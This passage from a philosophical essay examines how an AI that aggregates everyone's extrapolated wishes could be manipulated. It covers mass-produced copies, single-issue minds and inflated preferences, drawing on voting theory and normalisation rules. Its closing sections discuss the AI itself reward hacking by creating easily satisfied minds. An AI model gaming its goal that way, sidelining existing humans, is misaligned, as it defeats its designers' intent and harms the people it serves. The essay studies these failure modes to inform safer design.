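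The model leaves out several obstacles. Hardware would become more expensive as makers of copies competed for it, copies might change their minds, and others might notice copying on such a large scale. But if the prize is control of the whole future, V could exceed cH by so many orders of magnitude that these obstacles would have to be enormous to remove the incentive.

### Discounts for copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If Dr. Evil and his trillion copies had one vote between them, he would gain nothing by making them, and he would lose influence if any of them came to disagree with him. As a possible rationale, Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two copies of an AI may be more closely related than one person's distant past and present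 selves. Related copies might therefore hold some rights and responsibilities jointly. Their examples are intellectual property and reputation, but votes could work the same way.

A determined maker would then switch from copies to offspring. He could blend his mind with someone else's, or pay a company to design new minds with his opinions but none of his memories. If each of these minds gets a full vote, the rule achieves little. If they must share their makers' votes, the rule starts to resemble a hereditary class system. Human children get a vote without reducing their parents' votes. But if every member of a digital family copied itself once in each of ten rounds, each would end up with 1/1,024 of a vote, however different they had become. A mind designed by a company would have no vote, since the company has none to share.

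Weighting each being by how much it differs from the others avoids questions of ancestry. A trillion near-identical minds would form a cluster with little more weight than one person. But ordinary people who resemble one another form clusters too. If nine people in ten want one thing, the tenth wants another, and each camp counts as a cluster, the result is a tie. A stricter version weights beings only by what they want. The first being with a given wish counts fully, the second counts a tenth as much, the third a hundredth, and so on, so no wish can have more than 10/9 of a vote behind it. This stops Dr. Evil from capturing the count with copies, but it also means that eight billion people who want to go on living barely outweigh one person who wants them dead.

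The maker can respond by varying his copies in ways that the rule counts as differences but that don't matter to him. Forty yes-or-no traits, such as liking opera or fearing spiders, give about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a mind with any of these combinations can still want him to rule. If the rule requires larger differences, he needs to vary more traits.

*Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) describes the same problem for an AI told to create as many good lives as possible. If its designers tell it that identical lives have no independent value, it will probably make lives that differ trivially. The designers must therefore define how different two lives have to be to count separately, and Kent warns that people could use such definitions to dehumanise groups they dislike. He thinks a sensible measure might treat any two people now alive as infinitely far apart. This protects humans, but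 it would count two very similar humans as two and two equally similar digital minds as less than two, which similarity alone can't justify. Kent also points out that humans resemble one another while Nozick's utility monster is unique. A discount for similarity would therefore strengthen the monster's claim.

Weight could instead depend on computing power, so that an archive of compressed files would count for almost nothing. But then anyone could buy influence by buying hardware. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, all living humans together perform 8.3 × 10^24. That is just over a quarter of the world's AI computing power in 2050 under Shiller's moderate scenario. Someone who controlled that much hardware could match humanity's weight with a single enormous mind. They could also increase a mind's weight by running it on wasteful software.

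Counting hours of unique experience removes the reward for waste. A person of 34 has lived about 300,000 hours, so a copy with one hour of its own experience would count as 1/300,000 of that person. If 300,000 is the average, humanity has about 2.5 quadrillion hours, and a trillion copies with an hour each would have only 0.04% as much. To match humanity, each copy would need about 2,500 hours, or 104 days, which takes two and a half hours at a thousand times human speed. Dr. Evil would need far more hardware than he does in the story, but he could still outweigh humanity. The rule would also give a seventy-year-old ten times as much say as a seven-year-old.

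A more radical fix counts every human mind that could exist, so that creating one adds nothing to the count. The designers then have to specify which possible minds are human. They might choose a typical mind and include everything within a certain distance of it, but their choice of that mind would largely decide the outcome. If they used the average of all existing minds, Dr. Evil's copies would be more than 99% of the minds averaged. If they drew a boundary around all existing minds, he could stretch it by creating a few very strange ones. Even with a good boundary, the AI would act almost entirely on the wishes of people who will never exist.

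A cutoff date before uploading was possible would block all of these moves, though only by excluding everyone born later.

### Whether a copy counts twice

Whether such discounts are fair depends partly on whether a copy has experiences of its own. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the view that they produce two streams of experience Duplication, and the view that they produce only one Unification.

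Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone would add none if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed elsewhere. Unification would also allow a brain to start producing experience because it had entered a state found nowhere else, then stop two minutes later. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, and Unification would imply that nobody can ever cause any pain.

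Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two, using the example of a computer that runs a mind and has each of its wires split lengthwise. He thinks a second stream of experience begins when insulation goes between the halves, because each half could then respond to different inputs on its own. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of a wire changes nothing, and moving the halves apart after they are insulated makes no important difference. Doubling every small component uses twice the hardware but doesn't create a second mind if the signals keep merging. When the separation is unreliable or incomplete, he thinks there can sometimes be a fractional number of experiences.

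By this test, Dr. Evil's archive adds no experience, because nobody is running the copies. But cryonics patients aren't having experiences either, and Arbital would still count the ones future technology could revive. A rule that excluded the archive for being inactive would also exclude those patients.

Kent comes closer to the opposite conclusion, at least about value. In his example, Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and terminally ill, and we can continue their lives only as emulations in isolated virtual worlds. We could run the lives of N different people, or run exactly the same life of Alice's N times. Repeating Alice's life takes fewer resources, because it needs only one scan. On the view Kent calls "replication futility", every run of her life after the first is worthless. On the weaker view, "replication inferiority", repeating her life is worth less than running the lives of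 different people.

Kent doesn't claim to have a full answer, but he finds it hard to shake the intuition that a billion identical Alices are worth less than a billion different people. Whichever view is right, he thinks it must also apply to near-identical lives. If a second copy of Alice's life adds nothing, making one patch of colour briefly look slightly different to her can't make that copy valuable. The unique experiences that Dr. Evil gives his copies would therefore add very little value.

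The two positions are partly compatible. Kent notes that someone can accept that Alice's experiences occur again and still think the repetitions add no value. Bostrom's main moral example involves pain, while Kent's involves good lives, and it is much easier to believe that a second identical happy life is redundant than that a second identical torture is. Bostrom's point about an infinite universe is also a problem for replication futility. If every possible life already exists somewhere, the view implies that no life we create adds any value.

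Neither view settles who should have a say. Bostrom leaves open whether two streams of experience belong to one person or two. So someone could accept that a trillion copies suffer a trillion times as much as one and still think they should share one vote.

AI systems are even harder to count, because they don't come in obvious units. Shiller notes that people can transmit, clone or fork a system that isn't tied to particular hardware. Counting one individual per machine doesn't solve the problem, because one machine can run several models. He cites 2025 papers by David Chalmers, Christopher Register and himself on how hard it is to decide what counts as one moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Even copies of ordinary software aren't always fully separate. When an operating system copies a running program, the two copies often share memory until one changes something.

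Suppose a company runs one trained model on 10,000 machines and holds a hundred million conversations with it. That is one individual if we count models, 10,000 if we count machines, and a hundred million if we count conversations. A maker will multiply whichever unit the designers choose, and conversations cost much less than machines. Shiller's method of counting roles is useful for forecasting but would make a poor rule for admitting voters, since anyone could add voters by assigning more roles. He also mentions counting basic computations, which avoids the question of identity but again lets people buy influence with hardware.

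### Voting rules that resist false identities

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem in online voting, where one person can open several accounts and vote more than once. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes. Majority rule isn't, since a few extra votes can change a close result.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified all the rules that are false-name-proof (no voter gains by voting more than once), never reward a voter for staying away, and treat every voter and every option alike. The most responsive rule draws two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one of the two, that option wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides between them. The other rules work the same way but sometimes pick any option at random instead.

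With two options, a vote of 100 to 1 therefore ends in a coin toss. With more options, even a unanimous favorite can lose. If all of humanity ranks the same option first out of ten, that option wins only a fifth of the time, because that is how often it is one of the two drawn. The rule cannot distinguish a crowd from one person with many accounts, so if it gave crowds any influence, people would have a reason to fake them.

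Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, show that much better rules are possible if extra votes cost something. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each voter and every vote after the first costs c. If there are two options and each has at least one vote, the best rule gives the leading side a chance of

min{1, 1/2 + c × lead}

An extra vote costs c and raises a side's chance of winning by at most c, so nobody profits from casting one. If c is 0.15, a side that leads by two votes wins 80% of the time, and one that leads by four always wins. With c fixed, the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, because large votes rarely end within a few votes of a tie.

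For an AI that decides the future, however, c would be tiny. If a copy costs $8 and the prize is worth $100 trillion, c is 8 × 10^-14. If all 8.3 billion people except one wanted the same thing, this rule would give it to them with a probability of about 50.07%. They would be certain to win only if making a copy for every living person cost at least half as much as the prize was worth. That threshold is close to the point at which copying stops being profitable in the contest model.

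Costs also protect the result less well when voters share them, since two people who want the same outcome can each pay for half an extra vote. The best rule that Wagman and Conitzer find against such groups can pick the less popular option however many people vote. If c is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, it does so at least 40% of the time in very large votes. Copies would be ideally suited to sharing costs, because they all want the same thing and would all benefit from having more copies on their side.

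These results assume that votes are the only information available about voters. Wagman and Conitzer mention limited identity checks as another solution, and an AI that could extrapolate everyone's wishes could presumably also identify copies. But a copy of Dr. Evil may be a conscious being, so excluding it from the count might harm someone, whereas deleting a false account harms nobody.

### Penalising copies for their origin

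If the AI can trace copies to their makers, it could reduce the weight of any copy that someone made to sway the count. The contest model gives a rough size for the reduction. If each copy has weight w, the equivalent of one full vote costs c/w, so copying stops paying once w is no more than cH/V. With the figures above, a copy could have at most about 1/1,500 of a human's weight. A trillion copies would still hold about 7% of the total weight. If the prize were worth far more than $100 trillion, as control of the future surely would be, the safe weight for a copy would shrink towards zero.

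Bostrom and Shulman think that practical reasons could justify limiting the political power of illegally made copies, even though the copies have done nothing to deserve it. They didn't choose to exist, and under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination their origin doesn't lower their moral status. Many legal systems once restricted the inheritance rights of children born outside marriage, partly to discourage the parents, but most have since abandoned these laws as unfair to the children.

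Punishing the maker would be fairer than penalizing the copies, but it might not deter him. If he succeeds, he controls the outcome, including his own punishment. If he fails, losing his single vote is trivial compared with what he hoped to win. Quotas and bonds could stop him beforehand, but only if someone can enforce them. Otherwise, deterrence depends on making the copies useless to him, at the copies' expense.

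The AI could limit that loss by giving the copies equal concern but very little say over how other people live. Someone who wants to rule the world would then gain nothing from a trillion comfortable copies of himself. But this wouldn't deter someone who mainly wants as many resources as possible to go to people like himself, because the copies' welfare would still entitle them to resources.

A much harsher option is for the AI to commit in advance to destroying mass-produced copies. If every potential maker believed the threat, nobody would make any, and nobody would be hurt. But if one maker didn't believe it, the AI would have to kill a trillion innocent beings or abandon the commitment. The designers would also need to build in the commitment before any copies existed, because afterwards the copies' preferences would make up nearly all of the AI's total, and the copies would prefer not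 to be destroyed.

Some mass copying would be innocent. Suppose a scientist who has never heard of CEV splits himself into a trillion copies to test a trillion hypotheses, planning to merge them once one finds the answer, and the AI happens to start before they merge. Deterrence is no reason to penalise these copies, because the scientist wasn't trying to win votes. But if the AI exempts them, Dr. Evil can have his copies do research too. The AI would then have to judge motives, which are often mixed. A company that makes a billion copies of a loyal worker may want both the work and the votes.

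The scientist's copies also help show what is wrong with Dr. Evil's. If a trillion innocent copies ought to outvote everyone else, then equal counting is right, and the remedy is to stop people making copies for votes. If not, Dr. Evil's motive is not the main problem, Dai's suspicion is correct, and the AI needs something other than a sum over individuals. To decide between these, people could ask whether their answer would change if the copies had lived apart for a day, a year or a century. If it did, that would suggest that a being gets its own vote by becoming different from others, not just by having separate experiences.

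Even if people agreed on this, the choice of rule would depend on whether an AI can trace deliberately disguised copies, and on how the cost of making one copy for every living person compares with the value of the prize. If tracing works, the AI can discount copies without changing anyone else's weight. If it doesn't, and copies are cheap, Conitzer's result means that any rule that treats everyone alike and gives nobody a reason to make copies will hardly respond to what people want.

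## Can strength of preference be compared, or inflated?

Someone who can't gain votes by copying minds might try to get more weight from each mind. Suppose an AI gives all of Dr. Evil's copies one vote between them. He could then build a single mind that wants him to rule a million times as much as anyone else wants anything. Whether he gains from this depends on what "a million times as much" means across different minds.

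### Why strength has no natural unit

The standard measure of preference comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who based it on choices between gambles. Suppose Alice likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and we score water 0 and coffee 1. If she is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, tea scores 0.7. Moving from water to tea therefore matters more than twice as much to her as moving from tea to coffee.

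We could also put water at 5 and coffee at 1,000,005. Tea would then be at 700,005, and Alice would make the same choices. The method lets us compare her wishes with one another, but not with Bob's. A programmer who multiplies all of a mind's utilities by a million only changes the labels. Shulman and Bostrom therefore regard superhumanly strong preferences as harder to create than easily satisfied ones.

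Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 doesn't supply the missing unit. As Mongin (1994) states it, the theorem assumes that every individual's preferences, and those of a social planner, fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework. It also assumes that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The planner's utility must then be

u = Σ a_i u_i + b

which is the weighted sum from earlier plus a constant that affects no choice. This is a powerful reason to use a weighted sum, and *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that designers who accept the axioms should probably drop anything else they wanted to add, such as a term for equality. But the theorem leaves the weights a_i open, because nobody can separate them from the scale of each person's utilities. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that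 outside the expected-utility framework it is often possible to identify both the utilities and the weights. Knowing which weights a planner uses still wouldn't show that they are fair.

Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer who doesn't know which person they will turn out to be. But the observer has to judge how being Alice compares with being Bob. For digital minds, the observer would have to compare an ordinary human life with the life of a mind that wants only one thing.

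### One strong wish under several rules

Suppose an AI must choose between options A and B. One being's utility for A is 1,000,000 higher than its utility for B, while each human's utility for B is 1 higher than for A. If the AI adds the raw numbers, the being outweighs any group of fewer than a million humans, but only because of the scales someone happened to use for the utilities.

Range normalisation rescales each function so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Everyone's gap is then 1, so two humans outweigh the being. Variance normalisation gives every function the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If we set the variance at 1, everyone's gap is 2, and two humans again outweigh the being.

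The rules give different results when there are more options. The table below shows the gap between the options a mind likes and those it doesn't, for 100 options that count equally in the rescaling. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each offered one of the rules as an alternative to the 0-to-1 scale, to show that the scale is arbitrary.

| Rule | Mind that wants one option | Mind that dreads one option | Mind that likes half |
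|---|---|---|---|
| Range: worst at 0, best at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sen's alternative: worst at 0, all options sum to 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sepielli's alternative: best is 1 above the mean | 1.01 | 100 | 2 |
| Variance: standard deviation of 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reject both alternatives in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*. They see no reason why either wanting one option or dreading one option should count for more, since the two are mirror images. Someone making new minds could also exploit these alternatives. Under Sepielli's, for example, one mind built to dread a single option counts for as much as fifty minds that like half the options.

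### The argument for equal spread

Range normalisation passes the mirror-image test, but it uses only the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly discuss people who are unsure which moral theory is true, a problem with the same mathematical form. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so Sophie must tell the truth.

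The same thing happens with beings instead of theories. Suppose the family has four members, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. Four lives are then one five-billionth of the utilitarian scale, so a single being that cared only about lying would outweigh almost five billion people who cared about saving lives.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a good rule should give everyone an "equal say", which they make precise in two ways. Their geometric argument treats each utility function as a point in a space with one dimension for every option. A being that is indifferent between all the options has no influence, so the distance from a being's utility function to the nearest indifferent one can measure its say. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the being's utilities, so equal say means equal variance. Other distance measures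 lead to other rules, including range normalisation, but straight-line distance is the only one in the family they consider that treats all directions alike.

Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power. They start from complete uncertainty about what everyone else wants, and ask how much a being can expect to gain, judged by its own preferences, from a tiny increase in its weight. Variance normalisation is the only rule that makes this gain the same for everyone while using one scale throughout. They would get a different rule if they counted only the chance of changing the result and ignored how much the change mattered.

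The paper considers the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This objection doesn't apply when the utility functions belong to beings, so the case for an equal say is stronger here than in the setting the paper was written for. But the paper compares only rules of this statistical type, and doesn't argue that any of them is better than measuring strength of preference directly.

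### Building single-issue minds

Equal spread still rewards certain designs. If a mind likes a fraction p of the options equally and dislikes the rest equally, its gap is

1 / √(p(1 − p))

If a mind wants only one option in 100, the gap is about 10, which is enough to outweigh five minds that like half the options and all oppose that one. For one option in a million, the gap is about 1,000, and for one in a trillion it is about a million. A superintelligent AI would have an enormous number of options, so Dr. Evil could recover the million-fold gap by narrowing what his mind wants.

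Matching the rest of humanity with ordinary copies cost him about $66 billion, at $8 a copy. If everyone else likes half of a million options, with a gap of 2 between the options each person likes and the rest, he could match all 8.3 billion people with about 17 million single-issue minds, for about $130 million.

But single-issue minds give up influence elsewhere. Equal variance gives every mind the same amount of variance to spread across the options, and a mind that wants one option in 100 uses 99% of it on that option. It has no say in how the AI ranks the other 99. If someone who likes fifty of the options built fifty minds that each want a different one, each of those options would have a gap of only 10 over the options that none of the minds want. Fifty minds that each like all fifty would make that gap 100. Single-issue minds are therefore useful mainly to makers who want one thing,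 such as to rule.

Range normalisation limits the gap between any two options to 1, but it doesn't penalise extreme preferences. A mind that rates every option as either perfect or terrible has full influence on any choice between the two groups, while a person with more moderate views has a smaller gap on most choices. Under variance normalisation, a mind can widen some gaps only by narrowing others, but there is no ceiling on how large a gap can be.

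Designers could try to penalise minds with narrow preferences, but an ordinary person who would give anything to avoid one disaster has a utility function of the same shape. It seems right that such a person should have a large say over that disaster. If the rule rewards narrow preferences, people might also narrow their own to avoid losing influence.

The list of options can be manipulated too. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on the same research, points out that variance normalisation changes when someone adds duplicates of existing options. Suppose a mind likes 50 options out of 100, and someone adds 900 trivial variations on the options it dislikes. The gap between its liked and disliked options rises from 2 to about 4.6, though its wishes haven't changed. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation. Designers could make duplicates share the weight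 of the original, but they would then have to decide when two options count as the same, as they already had to do for minds.

### Real inflation and exaggerated reports

Strength of preference can appear to increase in several ways that call for different responses. One is that a being might lie about what it wants, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that none of these rules is immune to lying. Under variance normalisation, for example, someone who likes half of 100 options could claim to want only the one in dispute, which would raise the gap between their liked and disliked options from 2 to 10. The post reports that variance normalisation resists this in some circumstances if people don't know what everyone else wants, but Dr. Evil does know, so he doesn't meet that condition.

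An AI that could extrapolate a person's volition could presumably also detect such a lie. It couldn't catch a single-issue mind lying, because that mind reports its wishes truthfully. The mind would give up anything else to get what it wants, and its choices would confirm this. Extrapolation might broaden its interests, as education sometimes broadens people's, but a careful maker would look for a design whose interests stayed narrow after any amount of thought.

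A maker might also change how a mind feels, for example by putting it in agony whenever Dr. Evil is out of power. Its wish for him to hold power is then strong in a sense that doesn't depend on the list of options, and ignoring that wish would leave a being in pain. Better lie detection doesn't help against either kind of design.

### What normalisation leaves out

Shulman and Bostrom object that an equal-say rule might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. If we count the thermostat as having preferences, it may want only one temperature out of 100. Variance normalisation would then give it as much say over the temperature as five people who are comfortable at half the settings. The thermostat cares about nothing else, and it costs very little to make. Limiting the extrapolation base to sentient beings would probably exclude thermostats, but it would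 still include the simplest mind that can feel anything.

Normalisation can also erase differences in suffering. Suppose an AI can spare one person torture or another person an itch. If it rescales their utilities using only those two options, the gap between the options is 1 for each person, so the result is a tie. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this approach narrow and prefer a broad one, which rescales across all the decisions the AI might face. Torture would then be near the bottom of both people's scales, and the itch would make little difference on either. Any narrow rule can also favour A over B, B over C and C over A, an inconsistency that the broad approach avoids.

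A broad scale works much less well for beings with different capacities. If the worst thing a tiny mind can feel is mild discomfort, range normalisation treats that discomfort as equal to the worst human agony. It also gives no extra weight to a mind that could suffer a thousand times more than any human.

This could weaken Moret's argument for including non-humans. In the earlier example, suffering minds with 10% of the weight outweighed humans because they cared a hundred times as much about the outcome. With narrow range normalisation, the humans would win by nine to one. The suffering minds could still win on a broad scale if ending their agony took up most of their range and continuing the simulations took up only a small part of the humans' range.

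How serious this objection is depends on why someone normalises preferences. They might believe that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart, which is hard to believe of a human and a thermostat. Someone else might accept that strengths differ but think it unfair to let a utility monster dominate, and so knowingly accept leaving out some real suffering. If there is no fact about how strengths compare, normalisation leaves nothing out.

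### What a better scale would have to measure

We usually judge how much other people want something partly by how they seem to feel. These comparisons may be difficult but still meaningful. *Interpersonal comparisons of the good* (Coakley, 2015) calls the problem "epistemic not impossible". Similar brains and behaviour provide some evidence when we compare humans. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that evolution tends to match the intensity of pleasure and pain to the strength of the behaviour they produce. An engineer could break this link by building a mind that feels much less, or much more, than its behaviour suggests.

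An AI would therefore need to measure feeling from a mind's internal workings, using a unit that applied to every mind. One candidate is the most intense state possible, in which a feeling takes up all of a being's attention and overrides everything else. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this is a true maximum, because a larger mind might contain more of the feeling. They also note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious, which could mean that something like the thermostat counts after all.

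Weighting minds by psychological complexity would deal with the thermostat directly. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that a being's interests count for more if it has higher moral status, which depends on its psychological capacities. But human capacities are not the highest possible. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being with higher moral status than a human, whose wishes would outweigh similar human wishes of equal strength. Some philosophers hold that no being can have higher moral status than a human, which would protect us, but it would be a convenient coincidence if status stopped rising at our level. Designers would also have to distinguish useful complexity from complexity that a maker had added just to make a system count for more.

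What people would give up for an outcome is easier to observe than how strongly they feel about it. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests a scale on which a dollar has the same value for everyone, so a person who would pay $10 for an outcome has twice the gap of someone who would pay $5. The commenter admits that this gives strange results for theories that place no value on money. Minds raise the same problem, because a mind with no other use for money would pay any amount for its one wish and so have an enormous gap. Measuring with a broad basket of resources instead of money might help, but a maker could build a mind that cared about none of them.

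### Wants that someone else cultivated

Political philosophers have long debated whether people can earn a larger share by acquiring tastes that cost more to satisfy. Dworkin (1981) argues in *What Is Equality?* against making everyone equal in welfare. In his example, Louis deliberately trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as other people. Equal welfare would require giving Louis extra money. Dworkin would give him none, because he thinks people should have equal resources, whatever their tastes cost.

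Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, also rejects Louis's claim, but only because Louis chose his taste. In a contrasting example, Fred loves fishing, which he can afford, while Paul loves photography, which he can't. Paul can't help hating fishing, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. Richard Arneson makes a similar distinction between choice and luck, and thinks people should have equal opportunities for welfare even if they end up with different amounts.

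In *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, Kaplow (2006) asks why anyone would choose an expensive taste, since doing so seems irrational. It is rational for Dr. Evil because he gets the benefit while the mind he builds has the taste.

That mind is more like Paul than Louis, because it didn't choose its wants. By Cohen's standard it has a claim to help, even though its maker cultivated those wants on purpose. Dworkin would normally deny that claim, but he makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treats as handicaps. A maker could exploit this by designing a mind with a craving it wishes it didn't have. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, reports that Cohen later stopped treating every chosen disadvantage as the person's own responsibility, and made an exception for expensive tastes that rest on a judgement of value. A maker could also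 exploit this exception by building in the judgement along with the taste.

These tastes make people worse at turning resources into welfare, whereas a super-beneficiary is unusually good at it. Dworkin's example of Jude is closer to the super-beneficiary's case. Jude had very modest wants until he read Hemingway and developed a desire to watch bullfights, but he still needs less money than other people to be equally well off. Cohen would let him have enough to travel to Spain, but thinks Jude could reasonably be expected to accept less than the normal income because he gets so much welfare from what he has. By this reasoning, super-beneficiaries should get fewer resources than humans, whereas a plain sum would give them more.

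Cohen also thinks that if someone innocently acquired an expensive taste and would accept free therapy to lose it, equality requires us to provide the therapy. Digital minds might be easy to edit, so an AI could offer the mind that suffers when Dr. Evil is out of power an edit that would stop it from caring whether he rules. The mind would probably refuse, since it wants him to rule and not just to stop suffering. Cohen generally holds people responsible for tastes they could unlearn, but this mind's maker designed its refusal too. And if a mind has only one wish, removing it might leave very little of the mind.

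This debate is about how well people's own lives go, and it gives much less support to wishes about how others should live. Cohen agrees with Rawls that pleasure in restricting other people's liberty has no claim in justice. Dworkin argues that even a defensible version of equal welfare would leave out political and impersonal preferences, which are about how society or the world should be. A being that didn't choose its design may therefore deserve help with its pain or expensive needs, but that doesn't entitle it to have Dr. Evil rule everyone else.

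### What would settle the question

If there is a fact about whether one being feels more strongly than another, the most useful evidence would be a theory that predicts intensity from how a mind works. Researchers could test it first on humans, by checking whether it predicts which of two pains a person will find worse. They could then apply it to uploads, whose structure would closely match a human brain's, and then to designs less and less like us. The evidence would weaken at each step, because researchers would have less reason to trust a strange mind's reports. But if the theory held up, makers could inflate a preference only by creating a being that really felt more, and an admission rule could limit how many such beings they made.

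If no such theory is possible, designers need a rule that is fair enough and hard to exploit. They could test a candidate rule by paying people to design the cheapest mind that changes the result, then comparing its cost with that of an ordinary mind with the same effect. The rule would pass if no special design bought more influence per dollar than an ordinary mind. Variance normalisation would fail if narrow minds were as cheap to build as ordinary ones. Even with a rule that passed, makers could still gain influence by building more minds, a problem that rescaling preferences can't solve.

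## Would the AI itself gain by creating beings that are easy to satisfy?

An AI told to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts can raise its score by choosing who exists, so it could create easily satisfied beings even without an outsider who wants power. Moret raises this problem when he asks how sentientist CEV should treat beings who don't exist yet. Under the most straightforward rule, the AI does whatever would best fulfil the extrapolated volitions of all the beings it expects to exist afterwards. It could then create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and grant those wishes. Moret calls this reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a stated goal in a way the designers didn't intend.

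The new minds would also dominate the AI's later decisions, because their combined preferences could outweigh those of existing humans and animals by many orders of magnitude. Moret expects the AI might then ignore humans and animals altogether. The preferences it satisfied instead might seem worthless to everyone who existed before.

Refusing to count trivial wishes would not help much. Shulman and Bostrom describe conditions that philosophers say a preference must meet to contribute to well-being. Some exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require that a being endorse its preference, or that the preference come with dispositions to smile or feel stressed. But a digital mind could want love, knowledge and achievement, as humans do, and get close equivalents of them in virtual reality using few resources.

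### Four rules and two test cases

Suppose ten humans each have a satisfaction of 0.5, where 0 means getting nothing they want and 1 means getting everything. In the first case, the AI could create 1,000 fully satisfied minds, but they would use resources that the humans need, and each human's satisfaction would fall to 0.1. In the second case, the AI could create 1,000 minds that never get anything they want, and their work would raise each human's satisfaction to 0.6.

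| Rule | Create nobody | 1,000 satisfied minds, humans at 0.1 | 1,000 frustrated minds, humans at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | 5 | 1,001 | 6 |
| Average satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| Satisfaction of those who already exist | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total frustration (lower is better) | 5 | 9 | 1,004 |

An AI that maximises the total would create the minds in both cases. In the first case the humans lose 4 between them, so five satisfied minds are enough to make up for it. In the second case the frustrated minds add nothing to the total, but they don't reduce it either, because the scale has no negative numbers.

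Designers could fix the second case by counting only satisfaction above some critical level c. A frustrated mind would then subtract c from the total. But a satisfied mind would still add 1 − c, so the AI would still gain in the first case by creating more than

4 / (1 − c)

minds. If c is 0.9, it needs more than 40, and if c is 0.99, more than 400. The incentive disappears only when c is 1. Each being then contributes its satisfaction minus 1, which is its frustration with a minus sign, so the rule has become the one in the last row.

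Maximising the average gives the right answer in the second case but not in the first, where nine satisfied minds are enough to produce the wrong one. It can also lead the AI to prefer creating one miserable mind to creating many contented ones. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) discusses this fault as part of a wider problem. Suppose the ten humans are at 0.9. Adding 1,000 minds at 0.8 lowers the average to 0.801, while adding one mind at 0, which gets nothing it wants, lowers it only to 0.818. If the AI counts only those who exist after it acts, it can also raise the average by killing anyone whose satisfaction is below average.

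### Counting only those who exist anyway

The philosopher Jan Narveson supplied the usual argument for leaving created minds out of the sum. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* quotes his slogan that he was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A human who falls from 0.5 to 0.1 is worse off, but nobody is worse off if the AI doesn't create a mind. The AI therefore can't weigh the thousand satisfied minds as a benefit against the humans' loss.

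The philosopher Peter Singer's "prior existence" view is a version of utilitarianism that counts only beings who already exist or who will exist whatever the decision. The National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011) contrasts it with the "total" view in a discussion of farm animals. On the total view, a farmer can make up for killing a contented animal by replacing it with another whose life is as pleasant. An AI could reason about humans in the same way and replace them with minds that are easier to keep happy. The prior-existence view blocks this reasoning because the new minds would exist only if the AI chose to create them.

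According to Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*, Singer once tentatively suggested applying the prior-existence view to self-conscious beings and the total view to all others, but then dropped the idea. The combination would have done little to prevent reward hacking, since an AI could create minds that were not self-conscious. Kazez (2011), in *The Empty Universe*, reports that Singer favours the total view in his later work because he thinks its problems are less serious than those of the prior-existence view.

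One problem, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, is that if we have duties only to existing people, we have no moral reason to limit the effects of climate change on later generations. If doing so would make people now worse off, we may even have a reason not to. Also counting people who will exist whatever we choose helps a little in ordinary decisions, but it would hardly help with a very powerful AI, whose choices would affect who is born almost everywhere. This also weakens the protection for humans. If the AI planned to create its thousand minds in two hundred years, most of the humans who lost out would be people whose existence depended on what it did in the meantime, so their losses wouldn't count.

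The prior-existence view also allows the second case, in which a thousand minds suffer to make ten humans slightly better off. Shulman and Bostrom describe "asymmetric" views that avoid this by counting a created being's misery against creating it, but not counting its happiness in favour. If we score a wholly frustrated new mind at −1 and a satisfied one at 0, creating the minds lowers the total from 5 to 1 in the first case and to −994 in the second, so an AI following this rule would refuse in both cases.

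An asymmetric view does better than any of the four rules in the table, but how well depends on its details. Some asymmetric views require the future as a whole to contain at least as much happiness as misery. Shulman and Bostrom note that people with such views may attach great importance to creating happy super-beneficiaries to offset the misery of others. An AI that held such a view and expected a lot of unavoidable suffering would have a reason to mass-produce happy minds.

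*The Time Relative Account of Interests* supports a compromise in which new lives have value, but benefits to existing individuals sometimes matter more. Suppose satisfaction counts m times as much for someone who already exists. In the first case, the humans' loss becomes 4m and the gain is still 1,000, so the AI refuses only if m is more than 250. Like a fixed multiplier on human votes, this weighting fails once the AI can create enough minds.

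### Preferences as debts

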